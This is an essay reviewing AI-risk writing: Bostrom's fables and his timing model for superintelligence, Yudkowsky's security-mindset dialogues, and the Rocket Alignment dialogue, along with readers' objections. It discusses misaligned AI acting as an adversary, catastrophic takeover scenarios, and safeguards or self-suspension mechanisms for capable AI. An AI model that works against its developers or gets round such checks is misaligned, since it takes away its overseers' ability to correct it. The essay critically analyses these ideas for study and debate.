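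At a public hearing, the king's adviser on morality says that it is a blessing that life is finite and that wanting to escape the dragon is undignified. A small boy shouts that the dragon is bad and that he wants his granny back. The crowd sides with the boy, and twelve years later the missile kills the dragon. The king asks why they started so late, since millions of people need not have died.

The dragon stands for aging. Bostrom states the moral himself, calling for urgent research and calculating that delaying a cure by one year would lead to more deaths than Canada has people.

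Bostrom says he took the adviser's phrases mostly verbatim from living writers, and he cites the bioethicist Leon Kass, so real opponents could hardly deny that they talk like this. But he also has the adviser say that human nature is nobly fulfilled only by getting eaten. The boy wins partly because readers don't want to side with a dragon, and his grief doesn't answer the claim that people live better when they know their time is limited.

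Even in this fable, the king waits once. A week before the planned launch, the chief engineer tells him that everything is ready. Launching immediately would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years. The king thinks for almost an hour, then sends her back to check everything again. At a hundred thousand deaths a day, a four-year delay would mean about 146 million deaths. The extra week is therefore justified if the checks lower the chance of a miss by at least 0.7/146, or about half a percentage point.

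The same calculation explains how Bostrom could write both fables. If the missile misses, the survivors can build another. If the owl turns on the sparrows, there may be no flock left to try again, which would justify a much longer delay. Bostrom chose how bad failure would be in each story, so neither fable is evidence of how bad it would be with AI.

### Fetching the egg quickly

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on both sides. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, then launching raises life expectancy whenever

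(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but waiting could make the launch safer. In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, and m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to launch is

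t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year, so that r is about 0.105. The formula then gives a wait of just over nine years, after which the launch would still have about a 19% chance of killing everyone. Waiting longer would lower the risk further, but by then more people would die during each extra year than the added safety would save.

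In his more detailed models, Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could test that system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is that developers should move quickly toward the capability and then be ready to pause, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully.

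Bostrom's main text doesn't mention the sparrows, but its advice comes close to Pastus's plan. In the fable's terms, the flock should fetch the egg soon and keep the owlet caged while the birds learn what they can from it. Scronkfinkle's great difficulty in 2014 was having no owl to practice on, which Bostrom now treats as a reason to get one. He keeps only the part of Scronkfinkle's advice that the flock should work on taming the owl before letting it out. The change is smaller than it looks, since Bostrom had already written in 2003 that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

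Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to an online forum, he explained that he had set aside how to minimize existential risk. He added that anyone deciding on the best timeline would have to consider other important factors. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

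Bostrom now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. But a heart patient chooses to risk only their own life, while launching a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of healthy young people who, by Bostrom's own account, can wait longer than the old and the sick.

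## The security mindset dialogues of 2017

Bostrom's sparrows disagree about whether to learn to control an owl before they fetch the egg. In November 2017 Yudkowsky published two dialogues about much the same disagreement, this time between computer programmers, who have real experience of building systems first and securing them later. He borrowed his main idea, the security mindset, from Bruce Schneier, an American security expert.

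### Ants by mail

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box contained a card for sending the company an address, and the friend was surprised that ants could come by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. He similarly thought of painting SmartWater, a liquid that people put on their valuables to prove ownership, on somebody else's valuables and then calling the police.

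Bruce Schneier argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He suspected that this habit is harder to teach than cryptography, but he praised a University of Washington course that was trying. One student in the course noticed that a car dealership gave her car back after asking only for her last name.

Engineers objected in the comments that they plan for failure too. One said they would rather have a bolt snap than the expensive casting it holds. Another commenter replied that engineers mostly consider failures that nobody intends, such as floods and lightning, while security people consider failures that an intelligent opponent causes on purpose. The commenter added that unintended failures are often far more common, so listening to the engineer can be wiser. Yudkowsky's critics and defenders later argued about whether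 training an AI is more like facing a flood or facing an opponent.

### Amber, Coral and the password file

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) takes place in a conference hotel. Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, asks Coral, a computer security professional, why security needs to be a separate subject. Programmers already have to stop their systems from crashing, and Amber asks why it is harder to keep intruders out.

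Coral answers that a program that takes one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, has 2<sup>8000</sup> possible inputs, roughly 10<sup>2400</sup>. If 10<sup>100</sup> of them make the program misbehave, a tester trying a billion random inputs a second should find the first bad one after about 10<sup>2291</sup> seconds. The universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old. But an attacker who understands the program doesn't choose inputs at random, and may find a bad one quickly.

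Amber concludes that the programmer faces someone who may be cleverer. Coral calls this almost right, but to her the important point is that something is selecting for the rare inputs, whether or not it is an enemy. Her correction matters for AI because training also searches an enormous number of possibilities and can find ones the system's designers never imagined.

Coral then divides Schneier's mindset in two. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. The rarer skill, which Amber suggests calling "deep security," means finding the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and getting rid of as many as possible. Her main example is how a computer should check passwords:

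1. The computer keeps everyone's passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a protected part of the disk, and the system is safe as long as nobody manages to read it.
2. Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker may steal the key as well.
3. Amber suggests hiding the key in a different place, so that the attacker has to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys in seven places.
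4. Coral's own solution is a one-way hash, a function h that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The computer stores h(p) instead of the password p. When somebody types q, it computes h(q) and compares the two. A thief who reads the file learns h(p), but typing that in doesn't work, because the computer hashes it again and gets h(h(p)).

Amber feels that seven keys would be silly but can't say why. The thefts aren't independent. If a thief had a separate one-in-ten chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But if there is a 1% chance that some bug lets the thief read the whole disk, the risk never falls below 1%, however many keys the disk holds. The code for each new hiding place may also contain such a bug.

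Coral would still protect the file as a second line of defense. She would also salt the hash, which means mixing a random string into each password before hashing it, so that a thief has to attack each user's password separately.

A former security consultant who commented on *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* pointed out a remaining weakness. A thief who has the password file can hash guesses on another computer and compare them with the stored hashes, with no login page to slow the guessing. This undermines an example Coral later gives Amber of how to write assumptions as plain facts. Coral assumes that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, so an attacker faces about 10<sup>15</sup> equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The trillion is rounded up from 7.8 × 10<sup>11</sup>, the number of tries an attacker gets in a month at one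 per second on each of 300,000 connections. The attacker's chance of success is then below 0.1%. But a thief with the file who can test a billion guesses a second would get through every possibility in 13 days. The limit on tries therefore holds only if nobody has read the file, which is the assumption Coral wanted to remove.

Programmers use deliberately slow hashes for this reason, but the consultant still thought anyone with fewer than 80 bits should feel uncomfortable. The consultant also complained that users send their passwords to the server at every login, although known methods let them prove they know a password without sending it. These criticisms apply Coral's method to Coral's example, so they count in favor of the method.

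Coral takes another example from Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. Companies were sending email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving bounced messages, some with bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq. Coral would set up the email so that it doesn't matter whether anyone registers the domain, while an ordinary paranoid would ask how likely that is.

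Shortly before this example, Yudkowsky steps out of character to apply the same idea to AI, an interruption that one reader said ruined the story. Somebody had told him that an AI left running overnight was unlikely to improve very fast. He replied that nobody should have to guess how fast it would improve. He said the system should suspend itself after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer, and should use a new ability only after an operator approves it.

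This removes the assumption about speed but adds another, that the system measures its own improvement correctly and actually stops. Coral's solution to the password problem works because mathematicians had already found functions that seem to be one-way, and Yudkowsky has no equivalent for alignment. At the end he tries to write an assumption about AI in Coral's style, that gradient descent will reach only weights with certain properties, but he admits that it isn't yet the kind of statement he wants.

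### A million to one

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber returns two days later, having invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build merchant drones. The drones will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods. Mr. Topaz, who runs the project, plans to think about security once he has a prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber worried that somebody might trick the drones into giving out money, he said that of course nobody was going to program them to do that.

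Amber hopes a few tactful tips from Coral could raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that effort usually multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. If her tips made him five times as likely to succeed, the odds against him would still be 200,000 to 1.

The curve in the title is p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), where p is the probability of success and x is the natural logarithm of the odds in favor, ln(p/(1 − p)). Multiplying the odds by five always adds about 1.6 to x. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and almost zero at either end, so the same 1.6 can change p a great deal or hardly at all:

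| Odds in favor at the start | x at the start | p before | p after a fivefold improvement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | −13.8 | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1 to 1,000 | −6.9 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| 3 to 17 | −1.7 | 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

Topaz would need more than seven fivefold improvements in a row to reach Amber's 10%. Coral would rather help a project that starts at 15% and might get to 30% or 80%. But reaching 80% means multiplying the odds by about 23, so she is assuming that help would improve that project's odds much more than Topaz's.

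Coral thinks nobody can rescue a company like Topaz's. An adviser without power would lose too many arguments, so someone with the security mindset has to be at least a cofounder. Investors can't pick that person, because they can't tell a real expert from somebody who talks impressively about risk. Coral says security would add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less, and any careful method has a faster careless version. If Amber's friends fund a safer rival, they will probably put another Topaz in charge, and the first Topaz will hurry to compete.

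A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* pointed out that the company in the dialogue stands for an AI lab. Another reasoned that if several labs are competing and some believe the first advanced AI will dominate, that AI will probably be insecure.

Coral's arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky made up her one-in-a-million figure. One critic asked whether she could make a million predictions like this and be wrong only once. The critic cited PayPal, whose founders didn't expect fraud to be a problem but succeeded largely because they became good at fighting it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Coral has misjudged Topaz, whom she has never met, and that if she has, his chance of success is 20%. His overall chance is then about 1%, ten thousand times her figure. If the visit improved those 20% odds fivefold, his overall chance would rise to nearly 3%. Even a little doubt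 about her own judgment would therefore make the visit worth her time.

One reader described a medical equipment company that made an ordinary in-house developer its chief security officer and paid for training and hacker conferences. After some years the developer could judge consultants and hire real experts, which Coral considers nearly impossible. But the same reader knew another big company whose security staff quit because they had too little influence, as Coral would have predicted.

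A reader who had worked in fraud prevention asked whether lax security is a mistake, since banks can usually afford their losses. Coral agrees that it isn't a mistake in software that can't do much harm. Whether it would be a mistake in AI depends on whether people could recover from a failure.

### Pupil or skeptic

Some of Amber's objections in the first dialogue are real. Many programmers would suggest encrypting the file, as she does, and the middle of the argument depends on that suggestion. She also keeps doubting that deep security is a different kind of thinking and not just cleverer paranoia. Coral never quite settles the question, conceding that "real-world categories are often fuzzy." But much of the time, Amber repeats Coral's last point slightly wrong so that Coral can correct her. One reader liked this because readers find themselves agreeing with Amber and then learn why she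 is mistaken. Her mistakes are useful for teaching, but Yudkowsky could cut most of them without weakening Coral's case.

Coral also has an unfair advantage. She warns Amber that Amber may be unable to think this way, so any doubt Amber expresses looks like a sign of that inability. Yudkowsky offers little evidence for such a gap in talent. Schneier thought the mindset was hard to teach, but he also wrote that anyone can practice it. A reader who had taken a security class reported that the exam scores had one peak, though you would expect two if people either had the talent or lacked it. This reader blamed security failures on company priorities instead. At one former employer, an attack succeeded because an engineer had used the ordinary print function rather than the safe one, and nobody had searched the code for that mistake. A defender who had discussed the sequel with Yudkowsky before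 publication conceded that Yudkowsky hadn't given much evidence, but said he had meant to draw attention to the hypothesis, not prove it.

In the sequel Amber mostly pleads. The skeptic is now Topaz, who never appears, so Coral refutes a man she knows only from Amber's description. At best, he represents a weak version of the skeptics' position. Amber makes one good objection on his behalf, that nobody can plan security for a system before knowing what the system will be. Coral answers that a plan is useful even when it turns out wrong, because it records which beliefs to test and which results should cause alarm. Her answer is also a fair reply to Pastus, the sparrow who wanted to fetch the egg first.

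Several readers thought of paying outsiders to break the drones, which Amber never suggests. One proposed a sandboxed test version with cash rewards, and another proposed $10 million for every hole. A third replied that companies often refuse to pay for bugs the boss doesn't take seriously. That is a good answer, but the dialogue should have had Amber make the suggestion and Coral answer it.

Yudkowsky's defender explained why such gaps are hard to avoid. Suppose Alice thinks counterarguments A and B are obvious, Bob thinks B and C are, and Carol thinks C and D are. An author with room to answer two can satisfy only one of these readers. The critic who had mentioned PayPal replied that an author can instead change the argument so that the objection no longer applies. For example, Coral mocks websites that require punctuation marks instead of measuring entropy. But entropy depends on how the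 user chose the password, and a server that receives "aaaaaaaaaa" can't know that. Coral could have asked why there is no good free tool for estimating password strength.

Other readers mainly wanted something shorter. One said they finished about a third of Yudkowsky's articles, another suggested cutting the finished dialogue by a third, and someone asked for a summary. The reader who had taken the security class recommended the lecture notes, which list principles such as "default deny" and probably contain more insight per line. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page from an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped write, explains in ordinary prose that security engineers defend against intelligent adversaries, while AI designers have to avoid turning a very capable system into one. The page is much easier to send to a busy person, but it leaves out Amber's failed attempts to protect the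 password file, which are the best explanation in either dialogue of how deep security differs from ordinary paranoia.

### Whether training fights back

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom from AI at about 5%, argued in 2023 that machine learning is not much like computer security. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole, but a language model works almost as well after someone swaps two neighboring layers. Developers can often double a model's size without changing anything else. Pope concluded that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from other fields to apply, including Yudkowsky's comparisons with rockets. A reader objected that these examples are about making a model capable, while Yudkowsky's comparisons are about giving it the right goal.

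Pope's better argument was that nobody is trying to defeat the training. When a security measure stops 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt and soon it stops almost none, but gradient descent doesn't search for ways around a training method that produces good values 99% of the time. He thought a parenting book based on the security mindset would be terrible. Pope accepted that users attack finished models and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, but he wanted methods that avoid creating one.

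Another commenter replied that the intelligence is inside the system. When developers choose a loss and training examples, they may be choosing an AI that will work against them, so they need to ask what could go wrong before they train it. The commenter, who lived with three small children, added that parents do childproof their homes. The two agreed that training isn't hostile but a misaligned AI would be. They disagreed about how many choices of loss and examples lead to a misaligned AI, which a story about passwords can't settle.

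Coral had anticipated part of Pope's argument when she told Amber that the danger comes from selection, with or without an enemy. Gradient descent selects for a low loss and can find strange ways to get one. But Pope is right that it doesn't adapt to the developers' defenses as a thief would, and Coral's lesson about the seven keys depends heavily on a thief who does. His 99% is reassuring if people can retrain the systems that turn out badly, but not if a single bad one is fatal. If developers used the method on a hundred systems and the failures were independent, the chance that all hundred came out well would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

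Pope also noted that security researchers can usually demonstrate that they have broken a system, while alignment researchers argue about what counts as a break. Some people in security won't take a weakness seriously until they see a working attack. Coral worries sooner, because she thinks any unexplained crash shows that her beliefs about the system are false.

### Cheaper proofs

One reader of the sequel thought the most promising plan was to make critical systems simple enough to prove secure, because a proof holds no matter how clever the attacker is. In 2017 such proofs took a huge amount of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of one small operating system, had taken about 20 person-years.

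Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to greatly reduce the work of writing such proofs. A language model may write nonsense, but a small, verified program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. This is deep security in Coral's sense, because nobody has to assume that the model is reliable.

Nobody could ever test Coral's one-kilobyte program on all of its 10<sup>2400</sup> possible inputs, but a single proof can cover every one of them.

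If Kleppmann is right, it will become practical to hold many more ordinary programs to Coral's standard, and her estimate of two extra years or 50% more time may become too high, though she would still be right that skipping the proof is faster. A proof also covers only the properties that somebody has written down precisely. Programmers can do this for "no memory errors", but nobody has yet written "doesn't want to hurt anyone" as a statement about a model's weights that a computer could check.

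## "The Rocket Alignment Problem"

For years MIRI looked for mathematics to describe an AI's reasoning and goals precisely. Outsiders often couldn't see what the resulting papers had to do with safety. Yudkowsky tried to explain the connection in "The Rocket Alignment Problem," a dialogue that MIRI published in 2018, a year after the security dialogues.

### A world without Newton

The dialogue is set in a world where people have airplanes and talk about rockets, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws of motion and gravity. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which has the same initials as the real MIRI. Alfonso has been reading the news and wants to know what her institute is for.

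Alfonso begins with the popular fears that people will use "spaceplanes" to attack cities or that evil spirits from the heavens will take over the craft. Beth worries instead that a rocket pointed at the Moon and launched may not end up there. She says it makes no difference whether Google, the US government or North Korea launches it, because nobody knows how to aim a rocket anywhere. Alfonso wonders about high winds and invisible barriers. Then he suggests that the pilot aim at the Moon and adjust on the way, and asks whether Beth can prove that this would fail. She can't, but she says that even her institute's crudest calculations, which leave out the air, suggest that it would.

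Alfonso asks why the institute doesn't study the Moon through telescopes and choose a landing site. Beth replies that choosing between craters is no use when you can't hit anything. She first wants to know why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun. Alfonso replies that the Sun has been circling the Earth for a long time, so she needn't worry.

Beth's main example of the institute's work is the "tiling positions" problem, how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth without landing. Alfonso objects that nobody will ever reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she uses cannons because people have had good mathematics for them since the sixteenth century, and she assumes a perfectly round Earth with no air because anything more realistic is too hard. She is alarmed that nobody can solve the cannonball problem, because anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find it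 easy.

Beth doesn't have the answer, but we do. In a short time t, a ball falls ½gt², where g is the strength of gravity. If it is moving sideways at speed v, the ground curves away beneath it by about (vt)²/2r, where r is the Earth's radius. The ball never gets any lower if these two distances are equal, which happens when

v = √(gr) ≈ 7.9 kilometers per second.

At that speed the ball circles the Earth every 84 minutes. It has much more to do with the Moon than Alfonso thinks, because the same rule applies to both. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as we are, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the Moon should move at 7.9/√60, or about 1 kilometer per second, and it does.

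The institute also works on adding up lots of tiny arrows, or vectors. Beth explains that her colleagues keep having to work out a rocket's position from its changing acceleration, an obstacle they call "logical undiscreteness." If a rocket starts from rest and gains 10 meters per second of speed every second, they could estimate how far it goes in ten seconds by treating its speed as constant within each second. Using the speed at the end of each second gives 550 meters. Tenths of a second give 505 meters, and hundredths give 500.5. The sums are approaching 500, but the institute has no theory of what "approaching" means here. Alfonso pictures a pilot missing the Moon because the computer can't add arrows fast enough. Beth tells him three times that he is connecting her mathematics too directly to a finished rocket.

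Alfonso then accuses Beth of doing philosophy and of wanting a certainty that is impossible in the real world, where it sometimes rains. Beth says no theorem will reassure her. She thinks the chance of success is now about zero and wants to raise it above that, not from 99% to 100%. Alfonso proposes aiming at the place where the Moon will be when the rocket arrives. Asked to sketch the path, he says it goes from the Earth to the Moon. He won't be more exact because of the wind and the fuel, and he still trusts the pilot to steer. Beth suspects that steering fins may stop working at high altitude.

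Near the end she offers a rule of thumb. An idea that seems completely solid might deserve 85% confidence under the best conditions, but one that merely sounds plausible and that nobody has managed to refute has roughly a 0% chance of reaching the Moon.

### What the cannonballs stand for

| In the dialogue | In the debate about AI |
|---|---|
| Spaceplanes, which Alfonso imagines as airplanes that fly higher | Ordinary AI, which skeptics expect to stay the same kind of thing as it improves |
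| Evil spirits that take over spaceplanes | News stories about machines that turn evil |
| A soft landing on the Moon | An advanced AI that does what its makers intend |
| Studying the Moon to choose a landing site | Deciding which goals to give an AI |
| "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel" by cannon | "Good old-fashioned AI," built from logical rules that people wrote by hand |
| Cannonballs circling the Earth, or "tiling positions" | Tiling agents |
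| "Logical undiscreteness" | Logical uncertainty |
| Steering fins that stop working high up | Corrections that stop working on a very capable AI |

Tiling agents are AIs that build successors with the same goals, which do the same in turn, like identical tiles covering a floor. Suppose an AI acts only on what it can prove, and will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act well. The successor also acts on its own proofs, so the first AI has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's, implies that a consistent system can't prove this about a system as strong as itself. Each AI in the chain could therefore trust only a successor with a weaker proof system than its own, and MIRI wanted a way around this.

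Logical uncertainty is doubt about something that already follows from what you know. The Pebblesorters fought a war over heaps of 1,957 before anyone noticed that 1,957 is 19 × 103. Under ordinary probability theory, anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic must give "1,957 is prime" a probability of zero, even before trying to divide it. In *Safety Engineering, Target Selection, and Alignment Theory*, an earlier essay that uses the same comparison with rockets, Soares (2015) complained that all existing tools for describing rational agents assume that the agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real computer does.

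Soares also proposed a test of progress, which was whether researchers could program an incredibly powerful computer with internet access, an automated factory and plenty of money to reliably make as much diamond as possible. If they could, in his view, they would have done a large share of the work on alignment. One reader was startled that this seemed to put Bostrom's paperclip maximizer closer to a safe AI than to the AI of 2015. Another replied that most of the disasters MIRI feared would happen earlier. For example, people might build a powerful system without knowing how its goals are represented inside it.

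A reader who reviewed the dialogue in January 2020 found the analogy elegant but doubted one part of it. The reviewer argued that knowing how things move in space is nearly all you need to aim a rocket, whereas an AI's behavior depends on how it reasons, what it perceives and what it wants. By the orthogonality thesis, you could understand good reasoning perfectly and still know nothing about the AI's goals. The reviewer granted that MIRI also worked on goals, but didn't expect much from that work.

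Yudkowsky's readers also know Beth is right, because they know people used Newton's physics to reach the Moon. Soares had been more careful in the essay. He pointed out that the first rocket theorists couldn't have known they needed calculus, and might have spent their time on Aristotle's physics or the aether, an invisible substance that physicists once thought filled space.

If we vary the story, as Dennett advised, so that Beth studies the aether, she could keep nearly all her speeches. She could still say that Alfonso connects her research too directly to finished rockets, that everyone is confused about the basics, and that it is hard to know in advance which questions will matter. Her speeches show why useful basic research can look irrelevant, but she could use them equally well to defend useless research.

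### Readers who missed the premise

Yudkowsky never tells readers outright that his characters lack calculus. An early reader predicted that some people would miss this and give up in confusion, and suggested stating it at the start. The dialogue now opens with a line about a neighboring world "where science took a very different course." At least one later reader still didn't realize that calculus was missing, and was infuriated that Beth never came to the point and suspected she didn't have one. Another reader remarked that the world has Google and North Korea but no theory of gravity and no Sun-centered solar system.

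Another reader liked the beginning but got tired of the back-and-forth after six or seven paragraphs and started skimming. This reader described the format as "humble and correct person argues with smugly incorrect person forever" and didn't think it would convince anyone.

Alfonso isn't entirely a straw man, since Soares wrote that people often asked MIRI a question like the one about the pilot and the tiny vectors, and Yudkowsky had probably heard it many times. But a newcomer to MIRI's work expected real AI researchers to be much more competent than the dialogue's spaceplane engineers, and was less convinced that the research was valuable after reading it. The newcomer found a plain essay about the same research far clearer. The January 2020 reviewer wrote that Beth's remarks about physics that we know to be true would probably strike MIRI's skeptics as smug.

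The dialogue helped some people. One reader had assumed that MIRI studied tiling agents because it expected future AIs to fail in that particular way. The reader doubted this but had no better explanation until Beth's talk about cannonballs suggested that MIRI studied such problems because they expose gaps in basic theory. Others said they had already known this, and one asked how well the dialogue worked on people who hadn't, but nobody had a good answer.

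The dialogue can be roughly compared with the 2015 essay, which a defender of the dialogue said began as an attempt to rewrite an early draft of it in ordinary prose. The defender thought the essay hadn't conveyed the idea very well, and that the dialogue was better, at least for people who already knew what MIRI was. However, the essay states the premise about calculus at the start and clears up the confusion about the tiny vectors in only a paragraph. The dialogue better shows how the misunderstanding keeps coming back in new forms, which is also why it is so long. The January 2020 reviewer spent about five minutes trying to work out what tiling positions reveal about tiling agents before deciding that the shared word was mostly a pun. Translating the whole analogy took the reviewer more effort than reading a direct account would have.

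### Why not just launch some rockets?

A reader wrote extra lines for the dialogue in which Alfonso makes what may be the most obvious objection, one he never makes in the original. He accepts that the first few rockets might miss the Moon or even fall on somebody, but says that the first airplanes crashed too, and people improved them through a mixture of theory and experiment. Beth replies that the first rocket to go very high and miss the Moon will have enough power to destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun. When Alfonso asks why she thinks so, she says that a rocket probably has to keep gaining power as it climbs. He tells her that her analogy between propulsion and information is getting strained.

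The parody correctly points out that the case for solving alignment in advance depends on failure being catastrophic, which missing the Moon would not be. A defender answered that an analogy only has to match in the respects it is used for, and that this one was meant to describe a kind of work, not to show that the work is urgent. The parody's author replied that urgency was the main reason for MIRI's research. Both have a point, but Beth does call rocket alignment the most urgent problem, because she says it will take the longest. That doesn't explain why people couldn't work on it after launching a few rockets.

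The January 2020 reviewer thought that leaving out the catastrophe had unintentionally biased the dialogue in MIRI's favor, and sketched how the argument might continue. A skeptic could propose building AIs slightly smarter than us, behind safeguards that only a much smarter AI could break, and learning from them. A defender of MIRI could reply that nobody knows whether the lessons would apply to a much smarter AI. Readers who already doubted MIRI would have learned more from that exchange than from another question about cannons.

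Someone else found the real space program reassuring because people landed on the Moon at the first attempt and a spacecraft reached it on the second. The count for spacecraft leaves out several Soviet rockets that failed soon after launch. Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometers in January 1959, and Luna 2 hit it that September. The first crew to try a landing did succeed, after other crews had rehearsed most of the trip. Another reader objected that the parts of a Moon rocket keep the same functions throughout the flight, while a self-improving AI would be like a rocket that used its exhaust to melt down and recast its own parts on the way.

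One reader sided with the spaceplane designers, arguing that once their ships reached orbit and kept missing the Moon, they could fit a curve relating its position to the direction of thrust. This would be good enough without a complete theory of gravity. The argument is better than anything Alfonso suggests. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from records of earlier ones without knowing why they happened, and developers similarly fit today's AI models to data. The argument also casts doubt on Beth's rule that an idea has no chance unless it is solid, since people built useful steam engines before anyone had a good theory of heat. A defender of the dialogue replied that nobody can count on finding the missing theory in time for the next launch. Fitting a curve to failed launches also requires surviving them, whereas the Babylonians could wait for as many eclipses as they needed.

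### The exploding Starship

In April 2023, SpaceX launched the first full test flight of Starship, its most powerful rocket, and it blew up before reaching orbit. The company expected to learn from the failure. Fortune (2023) explained that SpaceX prefers to fail fast and fix the next rocket, while NASA spends far longer looking for problems before a launch. NASA's new Moon rocket took more than ten years to fly.

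Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that someone whose biggest rocket doesn't fly perfectly the first time may be a great head of a rocket company but isn't qualified to run a company building advanced AI, and that no other human is qualified either. The investor Paul Graham replied that the risks are completely different, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had failed to make himself understood. The blogger Zvi (2023) reconstructed Yudkowsky's intended argument in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*. A species able to get a superintelligence right on its first try would find rockets easy and get them right on the first try too. Humans don't get rockets right on the first try, so they probably can't get a superintelligence right on the first try either.

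A commenter pointed out that SpaceX hadn't been trying to avoid a failure, so the explosion is very weak evidence of what people can do when they must. The important figure is the extra cost of getting the first launch right. An AI company could afford the equivalent of a 10% increase, but doubling the cost would be a problem, and a tenfold increase would require a difficult political solution. The commenter also objected that Yudkowsky was treating "you can't retry after a failure" as if it meant "you can't experiment," since engineers who have only one launch can still test the engines on the ground. Another reader thought that cutting the risk of failure from 10% to 1% might take ten times the money and time, so no budget could remove it entirely.

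In 2018 a defender of the rocket analogy insisted that it wasn't about how bad a mistake would be. In 2023 Yudkowsky used a SpaceX launch to make a point about how bad a mistake with AI would be. His tweet backfired because many people think of rockets as machines that engineers improve by blowing them up. It also appeared amid a good deal of unfair criticism of SpaceX. Zvi drew a different lesson from the launch. SpaceX had gone ahead without the proper launch pad because nobody wanted to wait for it, even though the company wasn't in much of a race, and Zvi expected AI companies to face more pressure than that.

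Another version of the metaphor is about probability. The Moon covers about 1/200,000 of the full sphere of the sky, so a rocket launched in a random direction will almost certainly miss it. By analogy, an AI will almost certainly end up with the wrong goals unless someone knows how to aim it. A critic replied that an AI's values are far more robust to mistakes than a rocket's course. The small fraction matters only if training resembles choosing a direction at random, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

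### An asteroid in 1666

One alignment researcher took the metaphor more literally and asked what a real Moon trip had required. Besides orbital mechanics, engineers needed powerful fuels that wouldn't explode on the launch pad, and people lost fingers to some early candidates. Somebody in 1800 who wanted to reach the Moon might have guessed that chemistry and better metals would help, but would have been wrong to scold chemists for not working on Moon travel. In 1400, the first task would have been to invent systematic science. The comparison with AI therefore depends on how far AI research has progressed, and the researcher concluded that both theory and experiments on today's systems were worth pursuing.

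A later writer thought the rocket analogy made MIRI's sort of research look unreasonably stubborn and, to show why, imagined an asteroid appearing over England in 1666. Some scholars study cannonballs, others drop stones from towers, and a man named Isaac wants a general theory of "Throwability." Isaac has no reason to object to the cannonball research, because the asteroid obeys the same laws as a cannonball and he can discover those laws only by watching how things move.

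In the writer's second story, Isaac worries about what he calls fluxions, which he notices in cooling coffee and swinging pendulums. He believes some fluxions will be very dangerous to England. Other scholars start a profitable business in coffee and pendulums and ask him why he won't study coffee. He answers that coffee may be a small, unusual part of the subject, and that the dangerous fluxions may resemble it only in the one respect he doesn't yet understand. He would study every kind if he had more time, but he thinks the danger is close, so he bets on a general theory, though he expects to make no progress.

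Newton really did call rates of change fluxions, and both examples can be described by equations for how something changes given its current state. If T is the coffee's temperature, R the room's, and k a constant that depends on the cup, then dT/dt = −k(T − R). If θ is the angle of a pendulum of length L, then d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ. The coffee stands for today's AI models, and Isaac for researchers who expect dangerous AI to be so different that studying those models won't help much.

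The second story is fairer than Yudkowsky's because its author says Isaac's idea may point to differential equations or to nothing. Its weakness is that the real Newton relied heavily on other people's measurements of planets, comets and tides. A theorist who refuses to look at coffee gives up one of the few ways to find out a theory is wrong.

### MIRI changes course

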